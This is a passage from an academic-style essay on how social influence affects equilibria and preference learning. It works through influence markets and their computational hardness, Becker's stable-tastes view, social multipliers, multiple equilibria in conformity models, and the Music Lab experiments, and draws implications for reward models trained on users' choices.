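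These hardness results are relative to PPAD, and nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. Part of the case that they do comes from cryptography, and *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several results that derive the hardness of PPAD from cryptographic assumptions. In 2026, preprints from OpenAI and from Anthropic's Claude reported faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT, which would refute a related assumption that 3-SAT takes fully exponential time. Deng and colleagues note that the reported savings are too small to contradict the corresponding assumption about PPAD.

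The task is easier when the influence graph is hierarchical. Chen and Teng call a graph hierarchical if it fits onto a tree, with a limited number of traders at each branching point and influence running only within a branching point or between adjacent ones. Their method tries every set of prices on a fine grid. For each set, it guesses what the trader at the top of the tree buys and how much each branch consumes in total, then repeats the procedure within each branch. The guesses multiply at every level, but a balanced tree of $m$ traders has only about $\log m$ levels, so the total time is $m^{O(\log m)}$. The method requires a fixed number of goods and an equilibrium in which every price is at least $1/m^a$ for some constant $a$.

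That running time isn't polynomial. With 1,000 traders and an exponent of $\log_2 m$, it would mean about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with roughly $10^{301}$ for a method that takes $2^m$ steps. It's also unclear how many real social networks are hierarchical in this sense, since people's colleagues, relatives and friends tend to overlap in ways a tree can't represent.

### The polynomial-time result for influence Fisher markets

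Zhao, Goktas and Greenwald (2023), in *Fisher Markets with Social Influence*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. In a Fisher market, buyers arrive with fixed budgets instead of goods to sell. Zhao and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists on any influence graph if each buyer's utility is continuous, is concave in her own bundle (so that extra units never become more valuable as she gets more), and always leaves her wanting something more. They also give a polynomial-time method for finding one, under stronger conditions:

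- utility is homogeneous in her own bundle, so that doubling the bundle doubles her utility if her neighbours' bundles stay the same;
- utility is jointly concave, which means concave in her own bundle and her neighbours' bundles taken together;
- utility is smooth.

The difference comes from the utilities rather than the switch to Fisher markets, since Chen and Teng's hardness results hold for Fisher markets too. A linear influence utility includes products of two people's quantities, which aren't jointly concave. For example, take $u = xy$, where $x$ is the quantity one person has and $y$ is the quantity her friend has. It equals 0 at $(0,0)$ and 4 at $(2,2)$, so a jointly concave function with those values would have to be at least 2 at the midpoint $(1,1)$, but $u$ is only 1 there. The product is essential to the model because it lets the friend's purchase raise the value of hers.

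In fact, homogeneity and joint concavity together leave no room for social influence at all. Let $x$ be a buyer's bundle, let $y$ and $y'$ be any two possibilities for her neighbours' bundles, and let $\lambda$ be a number between 0 and 1. Joint concavity gives

$$u\big(x,\ \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y'\big)\ \ge\ \lambda\,u\big(x/\lambda,\ y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,u(0,\ y').$$

By homogeneity, the first term on the right is $u(x,y)$ and the second is zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the left side tends to $u(x,y')$ by continuity, so $u(x,y') \ge u(x,y)$. Swapping $y$ and $y'$ gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal and her utility doesn't depend on what her neighbours have. Taken literally, the theorem therefore covers only markets without influence. Weaker assumptions might extend it to some markets with influence, but that would require another proof.

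Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on randomly generated markets, where it converged at roughly the predicted rate or faster for two of three utility functions and slightly more slowly for the third. These functions don't satisfy all the theorem's conditions, so the experiments cover cases beyond it. In one function, a buyer's utility is the sum of her own and her neighbours' enjoyment, and in another it is the product. In both, her neighbours affect how well off she is but not which bundle she should buy, unless a neighbour's enjoyment is zero, which makes the product zero whatever she buys. In the third, she is only as well off as the worst-off person in her neighbourhood, so her neighbours can make her stop caring about extra goods but can't make her prefer one good to another. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about markets where a friend's purchase changes what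 someone wants to buy.

### What a system learning from such people would face

The inference from these models to value learning comes out differently for Megiddo's games and for Chen and Teng's markets.

In the markets, a learner could aim to recover each trader's fixed utility function, including the weights on neighbours' goods, and this target exists whether or not the market has an equilibrium. The conditional preferences that show up in people's purchases do depend on the equilibrium. In the example with two small traders, a learner that looks only at purchases could conclude that both prefer the first good, that both prefer the second, or that neither cares, depending on where the pair settled. Each conclusion would accurately describe the traders' conditional preferences without recovering their utility functions. In Megiddo's games, the utilities are part of the fixed point, so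 without a fixed point there is no settled ranking to learn. In the version with abrupt attitudes, a system that surveyed Ann about Bob every week could find her alternating between warm and cold indefinitely, even with no noise in her answers.

An equilibrium is sure to exist in many of these models, but not all of their conditions hold for online services. Someone choosing a song or a phone usually picks one and can't buy 0.4 of each, so her options aren't convex. The theorem by He and colleagues covers indivisible goods, but only with social anonymity. A display of what is popular in her country would fit that condition better than a feed of what her friends bought. The theorem is about economies with infinitely many people, so this at most suggests where problems might arise.

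Root and Sadler give two utility functions that lead a player to make exactly the same choices, whatever the others do. Under one, she is better off when the others do more, and under the other she is worse off. A learner that fitted either function perfectly to her choices could still be wrong about whether encouraging the others to do more would help her.

A learner can normally observe what people do instead of computing an equilibrium, so the hardness results matter less than they might seem to. Hardness becomes a problem when the learner has to predict which equilibrium people would reach after a change, for instance if it stopped showing them each other's purchases. Hardness could also mean that people aren't in equilibrium when the learner observes them. If they always reached one quickly, through a process that a computer could imitate, imitating that process would quickly solve a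 PPAD-hard problem.

But PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result. It means that no method is fast on every market unless all of PPAD is easy, but almost every real market could still be easy to solve. Chen and Teng's hard markets contain long chains of traders that pass signals along like wires in a circuit, with influences tuned to tiny fractions. Whether ordinary friendships ever do anything similar is an empirical question, and the proof gives no reason to expect it.

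## Becker and Murphy's fixed tastes in a changing social environment

The traders in Chen and Teng's markets respond to their neighbours without changing their utility functions. The economist Gary Becker argued for decades that economists should treat social influence in general this way, even when it looks like a change of taste. If he was right, a system that learns from feedback may have a fixed target, which would count against the thesis that the target is ill-posed.

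### From social income to stable tastes

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, noted that nineteenth-century economists wrote a great deal about envy, benevolence and the desire for distinction, and that these motives disappeared from the theory of demand as it became more rigorous. He brought them back by letting a person's utility depend on some characteristic $R$ of other people, such as their opinion of her or their standard of living. Part of it, $D$, comes from her social environment, and the rest, $h$, comes from her own efforts:

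$$R = D + h.$$

She divides her money income $I$ between her own consumption $x$ and efforts to change $R$, at prices $p_x$ and $p_R$. Her budget is therefore $p_x x + p_R h = I$, or, after substituting $h = R - D$,

$$p_x x + p_R R = I + p_R D.$$

Becker calls the right-hand side her social income, which is her money plus the value of what she gets for free from her social environment.

For charity, $R$ is the recipient's standard of living and $D$ is what the recipient earns. Suppose a donor has $100, the recipient has $50, and the donor likes to split the total equally. She gives $25. If her income rises by 20% to $120, she gives $35, which is 40% more. If the recipient's income rises by $20 instead, she gives only $15. A model that treats giving as just another good she enjoys buying wouldn't imply the second result, because it doesn't include the recipient's income. Becker cites evidence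 for both effects. Taussig estimated that in 1962 giving rose by 1.3% to 3.1% for each extra 1% of income, depending on the income class. Schwartz used American data from 1929 to 1966 and confirmed that higher incomes among recipients reduced giving.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, went much further. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, and that they look for a change in prices or incomes, including implicit prices, when behaviour changes.

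Stigler and Becker's first example is music. A person who listens to a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it, and they explain this without a change in taste. In their account, she wants music appreciation, which she produces from listening time and accumulated experience, and they call this experience consumption capital. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. Experience has then halved the time she needs to produce a unit, from an hour to half an hour. If she responds by tripling her appreciation from two units to six, her listening rises from two hours to three, even though she values appreciation the same as before.

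Heroin works the other way. Each dose gives a regular user less euphoria, so he needs more heroin to get the same effect. If a unit of euphoria takes two doses instead of one, and he cuts back only from 2 units to 1.5, his use rises from two doses to three, even though his tastes haven't changed.

For fashion, Stigler and Becker reuse the equation $R = D + h$, with $R$ as social distinction. When other people buy the new style, they lower $D$ for everyone else, who must then spend more to keep up. (Advertising, on their account, changes what people believe a product will do for them.)

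Becker later put these stocks of experience and influence directly into preferences. *Extending the theoretical lenses of behavioral economics* (Altman, 2018) quotes a 1996 book in which Becker distinguishes personal capital from social capital. Personal capital is built from a person's own past consumption and experiences, and social capital from the past actions of her peers and others in her network. She has less control over her social capital because it depends largely on what her peers choose.

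### The extended utility function

Becker and Murphy (2000), in *Social Economics*, write the resulting function as

$$U = U(x, y; S),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are goods and $S$ is social capital, meaning the features of a person's social environment that enter her utility function. They contrast it with the usual $V(x,y)$. With $V$, new friends shift the whole function, and an economist can't say much about what happens next. With $U$, new friends move her to a different point on the same function. Becker and Murphy want this partly because people choose their surroundings. A family that moves to a better neighbourhood for its children is comparing two values of $S$, which $V$ gives it no way to do.

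The effect of $S$ on what she buys depends on how $S$ changes the value of one good relative to another. At her best affordable bundle, the last dollar spent on $x$ and the last dollar spent on $y$ add the same amount of utility. If $x$ and $S$ are complements, a rise in $S$ makes the last dollar spent on $x$ worth more than the last dollar spent on $y$, so she moves money from $y$ to $x$.

For a concrete example, let $x$ be the hours a week she spends on an online game that costs $2 an hour, let $S$ be her friends' average hours, and let $y$ be the money she has left for everything else. Suppose

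$$U = y + (6 + 0.6S)\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2.$$

An extra hour is worth $6 + 0.6S - x$ dollars to her. She plays until that value falls to the price of 2 dollars, so she plays $x = 4 + 0.6S$ hours. She plays for four hours if her friends don't play and seven if they average five.

Complementarity doesn't imply that her friends' playing is good for her. Suppose she also loses $5 of enjoyment for every hour they average, because they used to spend that time with her doing other things. This subtracts $5S$ from her utility but doesn't affect her choice, since she can't control $S$. When nobody else plays, her four hours are worth $8 to her after paying for them. When her friends average ten hours, she also plays for ten, gains $50 from playing, and loses $50 from what they no longer do together. She now plays two and a half times as much and is $8 worse off. An engineer who treated playing time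 as a measure of what she wants would wrongly conclude that she prefers the second situation, a mistake that knowing $U$ would prevent.

### The social multiplier

Her friends are making the same kind of choice, so $S$ depends on everyone's behaviour. Suppose each person $i$ in a large group chooses

$$x_i = a_i + bS,$$

where $S$ is the group average, $a_i$ covers everything else that affects her choice, including the price, and $b$ is the strength of social influence. Averaging both sides gives $S = a + bS$, where $a$ is the average of the $a_i$, and therefore

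$$S = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 0.6$, the average is 10 hours. Now suppose the price of the game drops from $2 to $1 an hour, which raises everyone's $a$ to 5. If the others kept playing for 10 hours, each person would play for 11. But the others also respond, and the average rises to 12.5. The direct effect is one hour and the total effect is 2.5 hours, so the social multiplier is $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$. The same number comes from adding up the rounds of response, $1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + \dots$

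This matters for experiments on users, because a test on a few of them can correctly measure the direct effect of a change but miss the total effect, which the company wants to know. If the company tests the lower price on a scattered 1% of players, those players will play about one hour more than the other 99%. If it then lowers the price for everyone, playing time will rise by 2.5 hours.

Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, estimated multipliers by comparing how strongly a factor predicts behaviour across groups and across individuals. They note that Becker and Murphy define the multiplier slightly differently, though one measure is a monotonic transformation of the other. Among Dartmouth College students, who were assigned roommates at random, the multiplier for joining social groups was an estimated 1.4 on floors of eight students and 2.2 in dormitories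 of 28. Influence on academic achievement was weak. For crime, they estimated multipliers of 1.7 across American counties, 2.8 across states and 8.2 for the whole country. A multiplier of 8.2 would require $b$ to be about 0.88, and Glaeser and colleagues say they don't necessarily believe it.

The multiplier also depends on what people respond to. If they respond to their neighbours' fixed characteristics, such as education, instead of their behaviour, there is no feedback, and the multiplier in the model that Glaeser and colleagues use is only $1+b$. With $b = 0.6$, that is 1.6 instead of 2.5.

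At $b = 1$, the equation for the average becomes $S = a + S$. If $a$ isn't zero, this has no solution. In the game example, everyone would want to play four hours more than the average, which is impossible. If $a$ is zero, every value of $S$ is a solution. When $b$ is above 1, the formula can give impossible values, such as minus eight hours for $a = 4$ and $b = 1.5$, and any small increase in playing grows from round to round. There are only 168 hours in a week, so real responses must level off at some point, and a linear rule can't describe the whole range.

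For any fixed $b$ between 0 and 1, the equilibrium exists, is unique and varies continuously with $a$, so the problem is well-posed. But the equilibrium can still be very sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Raising $b$ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the multiplier from 10 to 20, so a learner could estimate everyone's preferences almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about how the group would respond to a price cut.

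### The case for a well-posed target

Even at $b = 1$, nothing has gone wrong with anyone's utility function. Replacing 0.6 with 1 in the function for the online game gives another perfectly ordinary function. What fails is the equilibrium. This suggests an argument against the ill-posedness thesis:

1. Each person has an extended utility function that stays the same while her behaviour changes.
2. When her preferences seem to change because of other people, only $S$ has changed.
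3. A learning system can treat $S$ as part of the state, which it takes as an input along with the song or the prompt.
4. The system should therefore learn the extended function. This function exists before the system starts operating, is the same in every equilibrium, and doesn't jump when behaviour jumps.

Becker and Murphy wrote about markets, so the steps about learning systems extend their view. The argument is good, and it easily accounts for the raters who preferred answer A until they saw that thousands of people liked B. If the reward model takes the displayed likes as an input, one function can fit both groups of raters. The woman with the online game, like the listener with friends, has a single ranking that covers both the world where nobody plays and the world where everyone does. This doesn't settle whether anyone could recover that ranking from her choices.

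Chen and Teng's utilities have the form that the argument requires, with $S$ as the weighted sum of the holdings of a trader's neighbours.

Megiddo's utilities don't have this form in general, because his players revise the utility functions themselves. Some of his cases are easy to convert. For example, if Ann's warmth towards Bob always equals the share of the time he helps her, his behaviour can enter a fixed utility function as $S$. But Megiddo's revision map also takes people's current utilities as an input. Suppose Ann excuses Bob's lapses if she already likes him and takes them as proof against him if she already dislikes him, so that her attitude persists either way. The same behaviour from Bob is then compatible with two different utility functions, and no function of his behaviour alone can describe her. An economist could make the utility function stable again by adding Ann's current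 attitude to the state, but that attitude is what the learner was trying to find out.

### Whether stable tastes can be tested

The premise that the extended function is stable may be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a person chose $c_t$ on each day $t$, and let $U(x;t)$ be 1 if $x = c_t$ and 0 otherwise. This function never changes and makes every recorded choice optimal, however erratic the choices were, but it doesn't help predict the next one. If economists may add anything to $S$, including things nobody can observe, then any change in behaviour can count as a change in $S$, and no evidence could show that tastes had changed. Postlewaite (2010) observes in *Social Norms and Preferences* that economists are often reluctant to include social factors in their models, and the freedom to add anything to $S$ is a good reason for that reluctance.

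Part of the dispute is about words. Callahan (2001), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a reply to Stigler and Becker's paper of the same name, objects that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. Zanella (2004), in *Social Interactions and Economic Behavior*, explains how both sides can be right. If preferences rank actions, such as playing song B, they change whenever other people's behaviour affects the ranking, but if they rank outcomes that include what others do, such as playing song B while three friends play it, they stay fixed and only incentives change. Becker, who argued for fixed tastes, also said in *Nobel Lecture* (1993) that investing in human capital "often alters the very nature of a person", and gave heavy drinking as one example.

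Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and call it trivial in one sense, since it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They defend it by its results. An economist who lets tastes change freely can explain anything, but one who allows only prices and incomes to change must give explanations consistent with the theorems about how demand responds to them. Their theory implies that a tax on a harmful addiction will reduce addicts' use only a little, while a tax on a beneficial one will reduce it a lot. It also implies that older people will adapt less than the young to a permanent change in their surroundings, because they have fewer years left to benefit from new habits, and that people in rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones.

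These predictions differ a lot in how much they support the theory. The ones about age and fashion are plausible, but many other theories imply them too. When it's unclear whether an addiction is harmful or beneficial, Stigler and Becker suggest using the response of demand to price to decide. That's a reasonable way to classify addictions, but the same price data can't then also test the theory's prediction about addiction.

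The charity prediction is the most convincing because the relevant part of the social environment was the recipients' incomes, which economists can measure without looking at how much anyone gave. The prediction that giving would fall as those incomes rose could therefore have turned out to be wrong. Its success supports one model of charity but doesn't show that tastes are stable in general. Elsewhere in the same paper, Becker admits that the social environment is hard to observe and proposes inferring its value from how a person's spending responds to her income. Anyone who does this has already used her behaviour to estimate the environment, so they need other evidence to test whether the environment explains that behaviour.

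Moving from hidden prices to $U(x,y;S)$ also gave up some of the discipline that Stigler and Becker were proud of. Theorems about demand restrict how people respond to prices, but not how $S$ may change the value of a good. Assuming that $x$ and $S$ are complements restores some of that discipline, because it rules out a fall in demand for $x$ when $S$ rises and everything else stays the same.

For a learning system, the useful version of the stability premise is an empirical claim that a function fitted in some social environments will predict choices in others, using a reasonably short list of measurable features chosen in advance. Suppose a listener starts playing song B because three friends play it, and keeps playing it after they lose interest. A function that includes only her friends' current listening will wrongly predict that she stops too. Adding her own past listening, a form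 of personal capital, might fix this. If total hours of exposure are a sufficient measure of that past, the engineer can test the new function on other listeners whose friends have lost interest. But if the function needs her complete history, no two listeners will be in the same state. Her tastes will then be stable by definition, and the system will have learned nothing it can use to predict other listeners' choices, or her own the following week.

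## How the same people can settle on different choices

Even if, as Becker argued, everyone has a fixed utility function with other people's behaviour as one of its inputs, the same people could settle on very different choices, because what each person does depends on what the others are already doing. Chen and Teng's two small traders, for example, could both settle on either good. A simpler model can be used to calculate when a group could settle on more than one outcome, and when a tiny change will move it from one to another.

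### A choice between two songs

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, study people who choose between two options and want to conform to one another. Say the options are songs A and B, and let $m$ be the share of people who choose A minus the share who choose B. It is 1 if everyone chooses A, $-1$ if everyone chooses B, and 0 if the group splits evenly. In the simplest version, three numbers describe everybody:

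- the private leaning $h$, which is positive if people tend to favour A for its own sake;
- the social pressure $J$, which determines how much more attractive a song becomes when most people choose it;
- the choice sharpness $\beta$, which is high if choices closely follow $h$ and $J$ and low if they mostly reflect personal quirks that the model leaves out.

The probability that a person chooses A is

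$$P(A) = \sigma\big(2\beta(h + Jm)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that the gap between the two scores now depends on what other people choose. In a large group, $m$ equals $2P(A)-1$, which simplifies to a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to 1. In equilibrium, the $m$ that people respond to must be the same as the $m$ that their choices produce:

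$$m = \tanh(\beta h + \beta J m).$$

When people have no private leaning ($h=0$) and social pressure is weak ($\beta J = 0.5$), an even split is the only solution, and the group ends up there from any starting point. For example, if 90% of them start out choosing A, then $m = 0.8$. When they all choose again in response, $m$ falls to $\tanh(0.4)$, or 0.38. It falls to 0.19 and then 0.09 in the next two rounds, and keeps shrinking towards zero.

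Now let $\beta J = 1.5$. If 55% of people start with A, $m$ goes from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44 and 0.58, and it settles near 0.86, where 93% choose A. If 45% start with A, $m$ moves by the same steps in the other direction, and only 7% end up choosing A. An even split is still a solution, but it is unstable because any small lead grows by about half in the next round. In all of these cases, the people are identical and have no preference of their own between the songs.

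(Strictly, this holds for very large groups. In a small group whose members keep reconsidering, chance would eventually carry the majority from one song to the other.)

### How a small change makes the average jump

Suppose people slightly prefer A. The table shows the share who would choose A if they ignored each other, and the shares the group can settle at when they influence each other.

| $\beta J$ | $\beta h$ | Choose A when ignoring others | Choose A in a stable equilibrium |
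|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 7% or 93% |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 55% | 10% or 95% |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 59.9% | 18% or 96% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 60.3% | 96% |

In the third row, a group can settle on B by nine to one even though most of its members would choose A on their own. On average, they'd be better off at the other equilibrium, where more of them would have the song they lean towards and they'd agree more with each other. But no member can move the group there alone. The outcome depends on initial support for A, with a tipping point just under 40%. Support climbs to 95% if it starts at 40%, but falls to 10% if it starts at 39%.

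The last two rows differ by less than half a percentage point in private support, yet the low equilibrium exists in one and not in the other. To find the point where it disappears, picture the curve $\tanh(\beta h + 1.5m)$ and the straight line $m$, which cross at every equilibrium. As $\beta h$ rises, the curve shifts until it only just touches the line on the low side. There the two have the same slope. The curve's slope at an equilibrium is $\beta J(1-m^2)$ and the line's slope is 1, so

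$$1.5\,(1-m^2) = 1, \qquad m = -\sqrt{1/3} \approx -0.577.$$

Putting this value back into the equilibrium equation gives

$$\beta h = \tanh^{-1}(-0.577) + 1.5 \times 0.577 \approx -0.658 + 0.866 \approx 0.21.$$

Beyond that point, only the high equilibrium is left. As $\beta h$ approaches it from below, support for A rises gradually to 21%, then jumps to 96%. If $\beta h$ then falls, most of the group keeps choosing A until $\beta h$ drops below $-0.21$, where fewer than 40% of people would choose A on their own.

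Harré (2018), in *Multi-agent Economics and the Emergence of Critical Markets*, uses models of this family to explain crashes in financial and housing markets, and describes both routes to a jump. A shock can push a market past its tipping point, or a gradual change in the market's parameters can remove the equilibrium it was in. Harré emphasizes changes in how uncertain people are, which in the model with two songs means changing $\beta$. If the group in the third row has settled on B and everyone's choices become about 16% less sharp, with $h$ and $J$ unchanged, support for A drifts up from 10% to 27% and then jumps to 90%. This happens without anyone coming to like A more, because people have become less consistent and the agreement on B is now too weak to sustain itself.

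### Moderate social influence

How weak does social influence have to be to rule this out? Glaeser and Scheinkman (2000), in *Non-Market Interactions*, give a condition they call moderate social influence, for people who choose an amount of something, such as hours of play. If $a$ is a person's own action and $A$ is the average action of her peers, the condition is

$$\left|\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial a\,\partial A}\right| < \left|\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial a^2}\right|.$$

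The condition requires that a change in her peers' average affect the value of her next hour less than an equal change in her own hours does. So if her peers all play an hour more, she changes her own playing by less than an hour. The woman with the online game meets the condition, because an extra hour by her friends adds 60 cents to the value of her next hour, while an extra hour of her own takes a dollar off it.

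Horst and Scheinkman's version, which Horst (2004) sets out in *Stationary Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games with Weakly Interacting Players*, counts every other person separately:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} \sup_x \frac{|U^i_{ij}(x)|}{|U^i_{ii}(x)|} \le \gamma < 1.$$

$U^i_{ij}$ measures how much person $j$'s action changes the marginal value of $i$'s own action, $U^i_{ii}$ measures how much $i$'s own action changes it, and the supremum gives the worst case. The others' combined effect on her must stay below her own effect by some fixed margin. Ten friends with an influence of 0.05 each satisfy the condition because they add up to 0.5, but ten at 0.12 each add up to 1.2 and break it, although none of them has much influence alone. Because the formula uses absolute values, a rival she wants to differ from counts as much as a friend she wants to copy.

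Under moderate social influence, a group has at most one equilibrium, and it has exactly one if people's possible actions lie in a bounded range. Glaeser and Scheinkman also prove that a group whose members keep responding to each other's last choices will reach this equilibrium from any starting point. Horst adds that the equilibrium varies continuously with circumstances. Together, these results make finding the group's behaviour a well-posed problem. They hold for any influence graph and don't require the group to be small. *Equilibria in systems of social interactions* (Horst and Scheinkman, 2006) proves existence and uniqueness results for infinitely many people. *A limit theorem for systems of social interactions* (Horst and Scheinkman, 2009) shows that when influence is not too strong, the equilibria of ever larger finite groups approach the infinite group's unique equilibrium.

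The influence graph still affects how predictable the outcome is. Suppose a million people each copy 60% of what a single leader does and otherwise follow their own tastes. There is only one equilibrium, but a forecaster has to know the leader's tastes to predict the average choice. If everyone instead responds to the average of all the others, individual quirks cancel out and the forecaster can ignore them.

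For the choice between two songs, the matching condition is $\beta J < 1$. Glaeser and Scheinkman also treat two-option choices with other distributions of taste, where the density of people who are nearly indifferent, multiplied by the strength of social influence, must stay below 1. If people are very alike, many are nearly indifferent at once, so a small lead for one option can change the choices of many people. Sorting people into groups with similar tastes therefore makes multiple equilibria more likely. A music service that showed each listener the download counts among people with similar taste could create several equilibria where a national chart had only one.

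There can be a single equilibrium even when the condition fails. With $\beta J = 1.5$ and $\beta h = 0.3$, social influence is too strong to meet the condition, but only the high solution exists. Several equilibria can also arise without conformity. In one of Glaeser and Scheinkman's examples, the members of two groups divide their income between two goods, and each wants to differ from the other group's average. If that desire is strong enough, one group can spend 55% on the first good while the other spends 45%, or the reverse, or both can spend half.

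Seemingly minor modelling details can also change the number of equilibria. In Langtry's *Keeping up with "The Joneses"* (2022), people care about their consumption relative to a weighted sum of their friends' consumption, and there is a unique equilibrium if these comparisons aren't too strong. Langtry notes that a related model, in which people compare themselves only with those richer than them, has several equilibria. Another, in which people mind falling behind more than they enjoy getting ahead, can have a continuum of equilibria.

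Even when there are several equilibria, jumps are rare. Glaeser and Scheinkman prove that if people's tastes differ in a way that affects how much they want to do something, then for almost every combination of tastes the equilibria are separate points. The same argument implies that a small enough change moves each equilibrium only slightly. Jumps happen at particular thresholds, such as $\beta h \approx 0.21$. This is somewhat reassuring for a learner whose users have stable tastes, but less so if their leanings drift, because a steady drift can eventually carry a group across a threshold.

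It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether two groups are in different equilibria or just have slightly different private leanings. Take two towns where 51% and 49% of people would choose A on their own, and let $\beta J = 0.95$. Each town has only one equilibrium, but the social multiplier is so large that they end up at about 63% and 37%. An observer who can't measure private leanings to within two percentage points might mistake them for identical towns in different equilibria. Glaeser and Scheinkman warn that the two explanations may be impossible to distinguish when people differ in ways nobody observes. Bisin, Moro and Topa, in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, fitted a model that allows for several equilibria to data on teenage smoking. They found strong influence both across whole schools and among friends, and pervasive multiple equilibria. This is evidence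 that influence among real people can be strong enough to produce multiple equilibria, but it depends on the model being right, because only one of each school's possible histories is observed.

### The artificial music market

Salganik and colleagues got around this problem in Music Lab by running the same market several times at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with teenagers, for two successive experiments. In each experiment, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group and the rest to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while people in the worlds also saw download counts from their own world. Every count began at zero, so any difference between the worlds had to come from chance and from how people responded to one another.

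The first experiment displayed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. (Its independent group saw a column in random order.)

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the absolute difference in a song's market share across every pair of worlds, then averaged the results for the 48 songs. If a song had 10% of downloads in one world, 3% in a second and 2% in a third, the differences would be 7, 8 and 1 percentage points, for an average of 5.3. Chance alone produces some differences, so they split the independent group into random halves a thousand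 times, with each half about the size of a world, and used the average difference between halves as the baseline.

In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and outcomes differed more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, but this difference between experiments is harder to interpret than the comparison with the independent group. Sorting the songs by downloads also changed which ones people saw first, so the larger effects may partly come from a habit of clicking on whatever is at the top. The participants also differed. Women and girls made up 36% of them in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

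A song's quality, measured as its market share in the independent group, constrained its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank from world to world, while the best songs varied most in market share. Knowing what people would choose on their own was therefore enough to predict that the best songs were unlikely to do badly, but not how the middling songs would rank.

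These results clearly show that the same kind of people, choosing from the same songs, can end up with different hits. They are weaker evidence for several equilibria, like the stable outcomes at 7% and 93% in Brock and Durlauf's model. People took part only once, so early participants could not revise their choices in response to later ones. In the first experiment, a song also averaged only about 17 downloads per world, so a few early downloads could put it well ahead. However, Salganik and colleagues found that inequality and unpredictability had become fairly stable by the end, which suggests that more participants wouldn't have changed the result much.

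The effect may not have involved anyone's utility, either. Salganik and colleagues' totals fit Krumme and colleagues' explanation that popularity affected only which songs people tried. In the first experiment, people downloaded a song after 30% of listens in the worlds with social influence and after 29% in the independent group. In the second, the figures were 40% and 39%. These totals could hide opposite effects on popular and unpopular songs, but if the download counts had made people enjoy songs much more in general, the gap would probably be larger.

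In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether false popularity could sustain itself. They inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular song appeared the most popular, and let 12,207 participants continue from there. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the full inversion didn't last, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. This matches the first study, in that a song ends up equally popular wherever it starts if people's private preferences about it are strong enough, while for most songs the starting point affects the outcome.

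### Many equilibria or many preferences

Someone who thinks tastes are fixed can accept all of this and still deny that the same people could have ended up with different underlying preferences. In Brock and Durlauf's model, $h$, $J$ and $\beta$ are the same whether 93% or 7% of people choose A. The group's choices have two equilibria, but each person has one utility function, which covers both.

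Kvasnička's *Markets, Social Networks, and Endogenous Preferences* models people who trade two goods. Each person has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much she wants the first good. After every round, the weight moves towards whichever good she and her neighbours consumed more of. If 70% of what they consumed was the first good, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.6. Kvasnička ran 123,900 simulations from random starting weights. In about 86% of them, each person came to want only one of the goods, but people differed in which one. In another 14%, everyone came to want only the more plentiful good. These percentages depend on which networks and supplies he chose to simulate. In some large star-shaped networks, the preference of the person at the centre was still shifting between the goods after 10,000 rounds.

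The defender could reply that the weight is just another form of Stigler and Becker's consumption capital. But the two models still differ in what happens when people stop seeing each other's choices. In Brock and Durlauf's model with $h=0$, people return to an even split at once, from either equilibrium. In Kvasnička's model, someone who has come to want only the first good keeps wanting only that, because she now responds only to her own consumption. An experiment could test which model fits people better by hiding the counts from those who had already spent time in different worlds. Music Lab couldn't do this, because each person took part only once.

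Multiple equilibria of choice are enough to mislead a learner that trains on observed choices, even if the defender is right about tastes. In the group that settled on B, 55% of members would choose A on their own. A reward model fitted to the group's choices puts B ahead by 2.2, although the members' private leaning puts A ahead by 0.2. More data from users at that equilibrium would produce the same result. The learner would also fail to predict a sudden change in support. If it had observed the group in the fourth row of the table at 18% support, and $\beta h$ then rose from 0.20 to 0.21, it would predict that support would stay at about 18%, but support would rise to 96%. The preferences it should have learned exist, are unique and have hardly changed, but it has treated the choices people make at one equilibrium as their preferences. To correct this, an engineer would have to add $m$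 to the model's inputs and collect choices made at different values of $m$, or with the counts hidden.

A different problem arises when the same people could have formed different underlying preferences. In Kvasnička's model, a learner that observes people at the end of a simulation can correctly conclude that they want only the first good. It can predict their choices, and hiding the counts would confirm its estimate. But another simulation with the same network and supplies could have left the same number of people wanting only the second good, and a learner would have been just as correct. Better data can't settle which preference the system should have served before either formed, and if the system's recommendations affect what people consume, they will have helped determine which one formed.

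## What choices and ratings reveal under social influence

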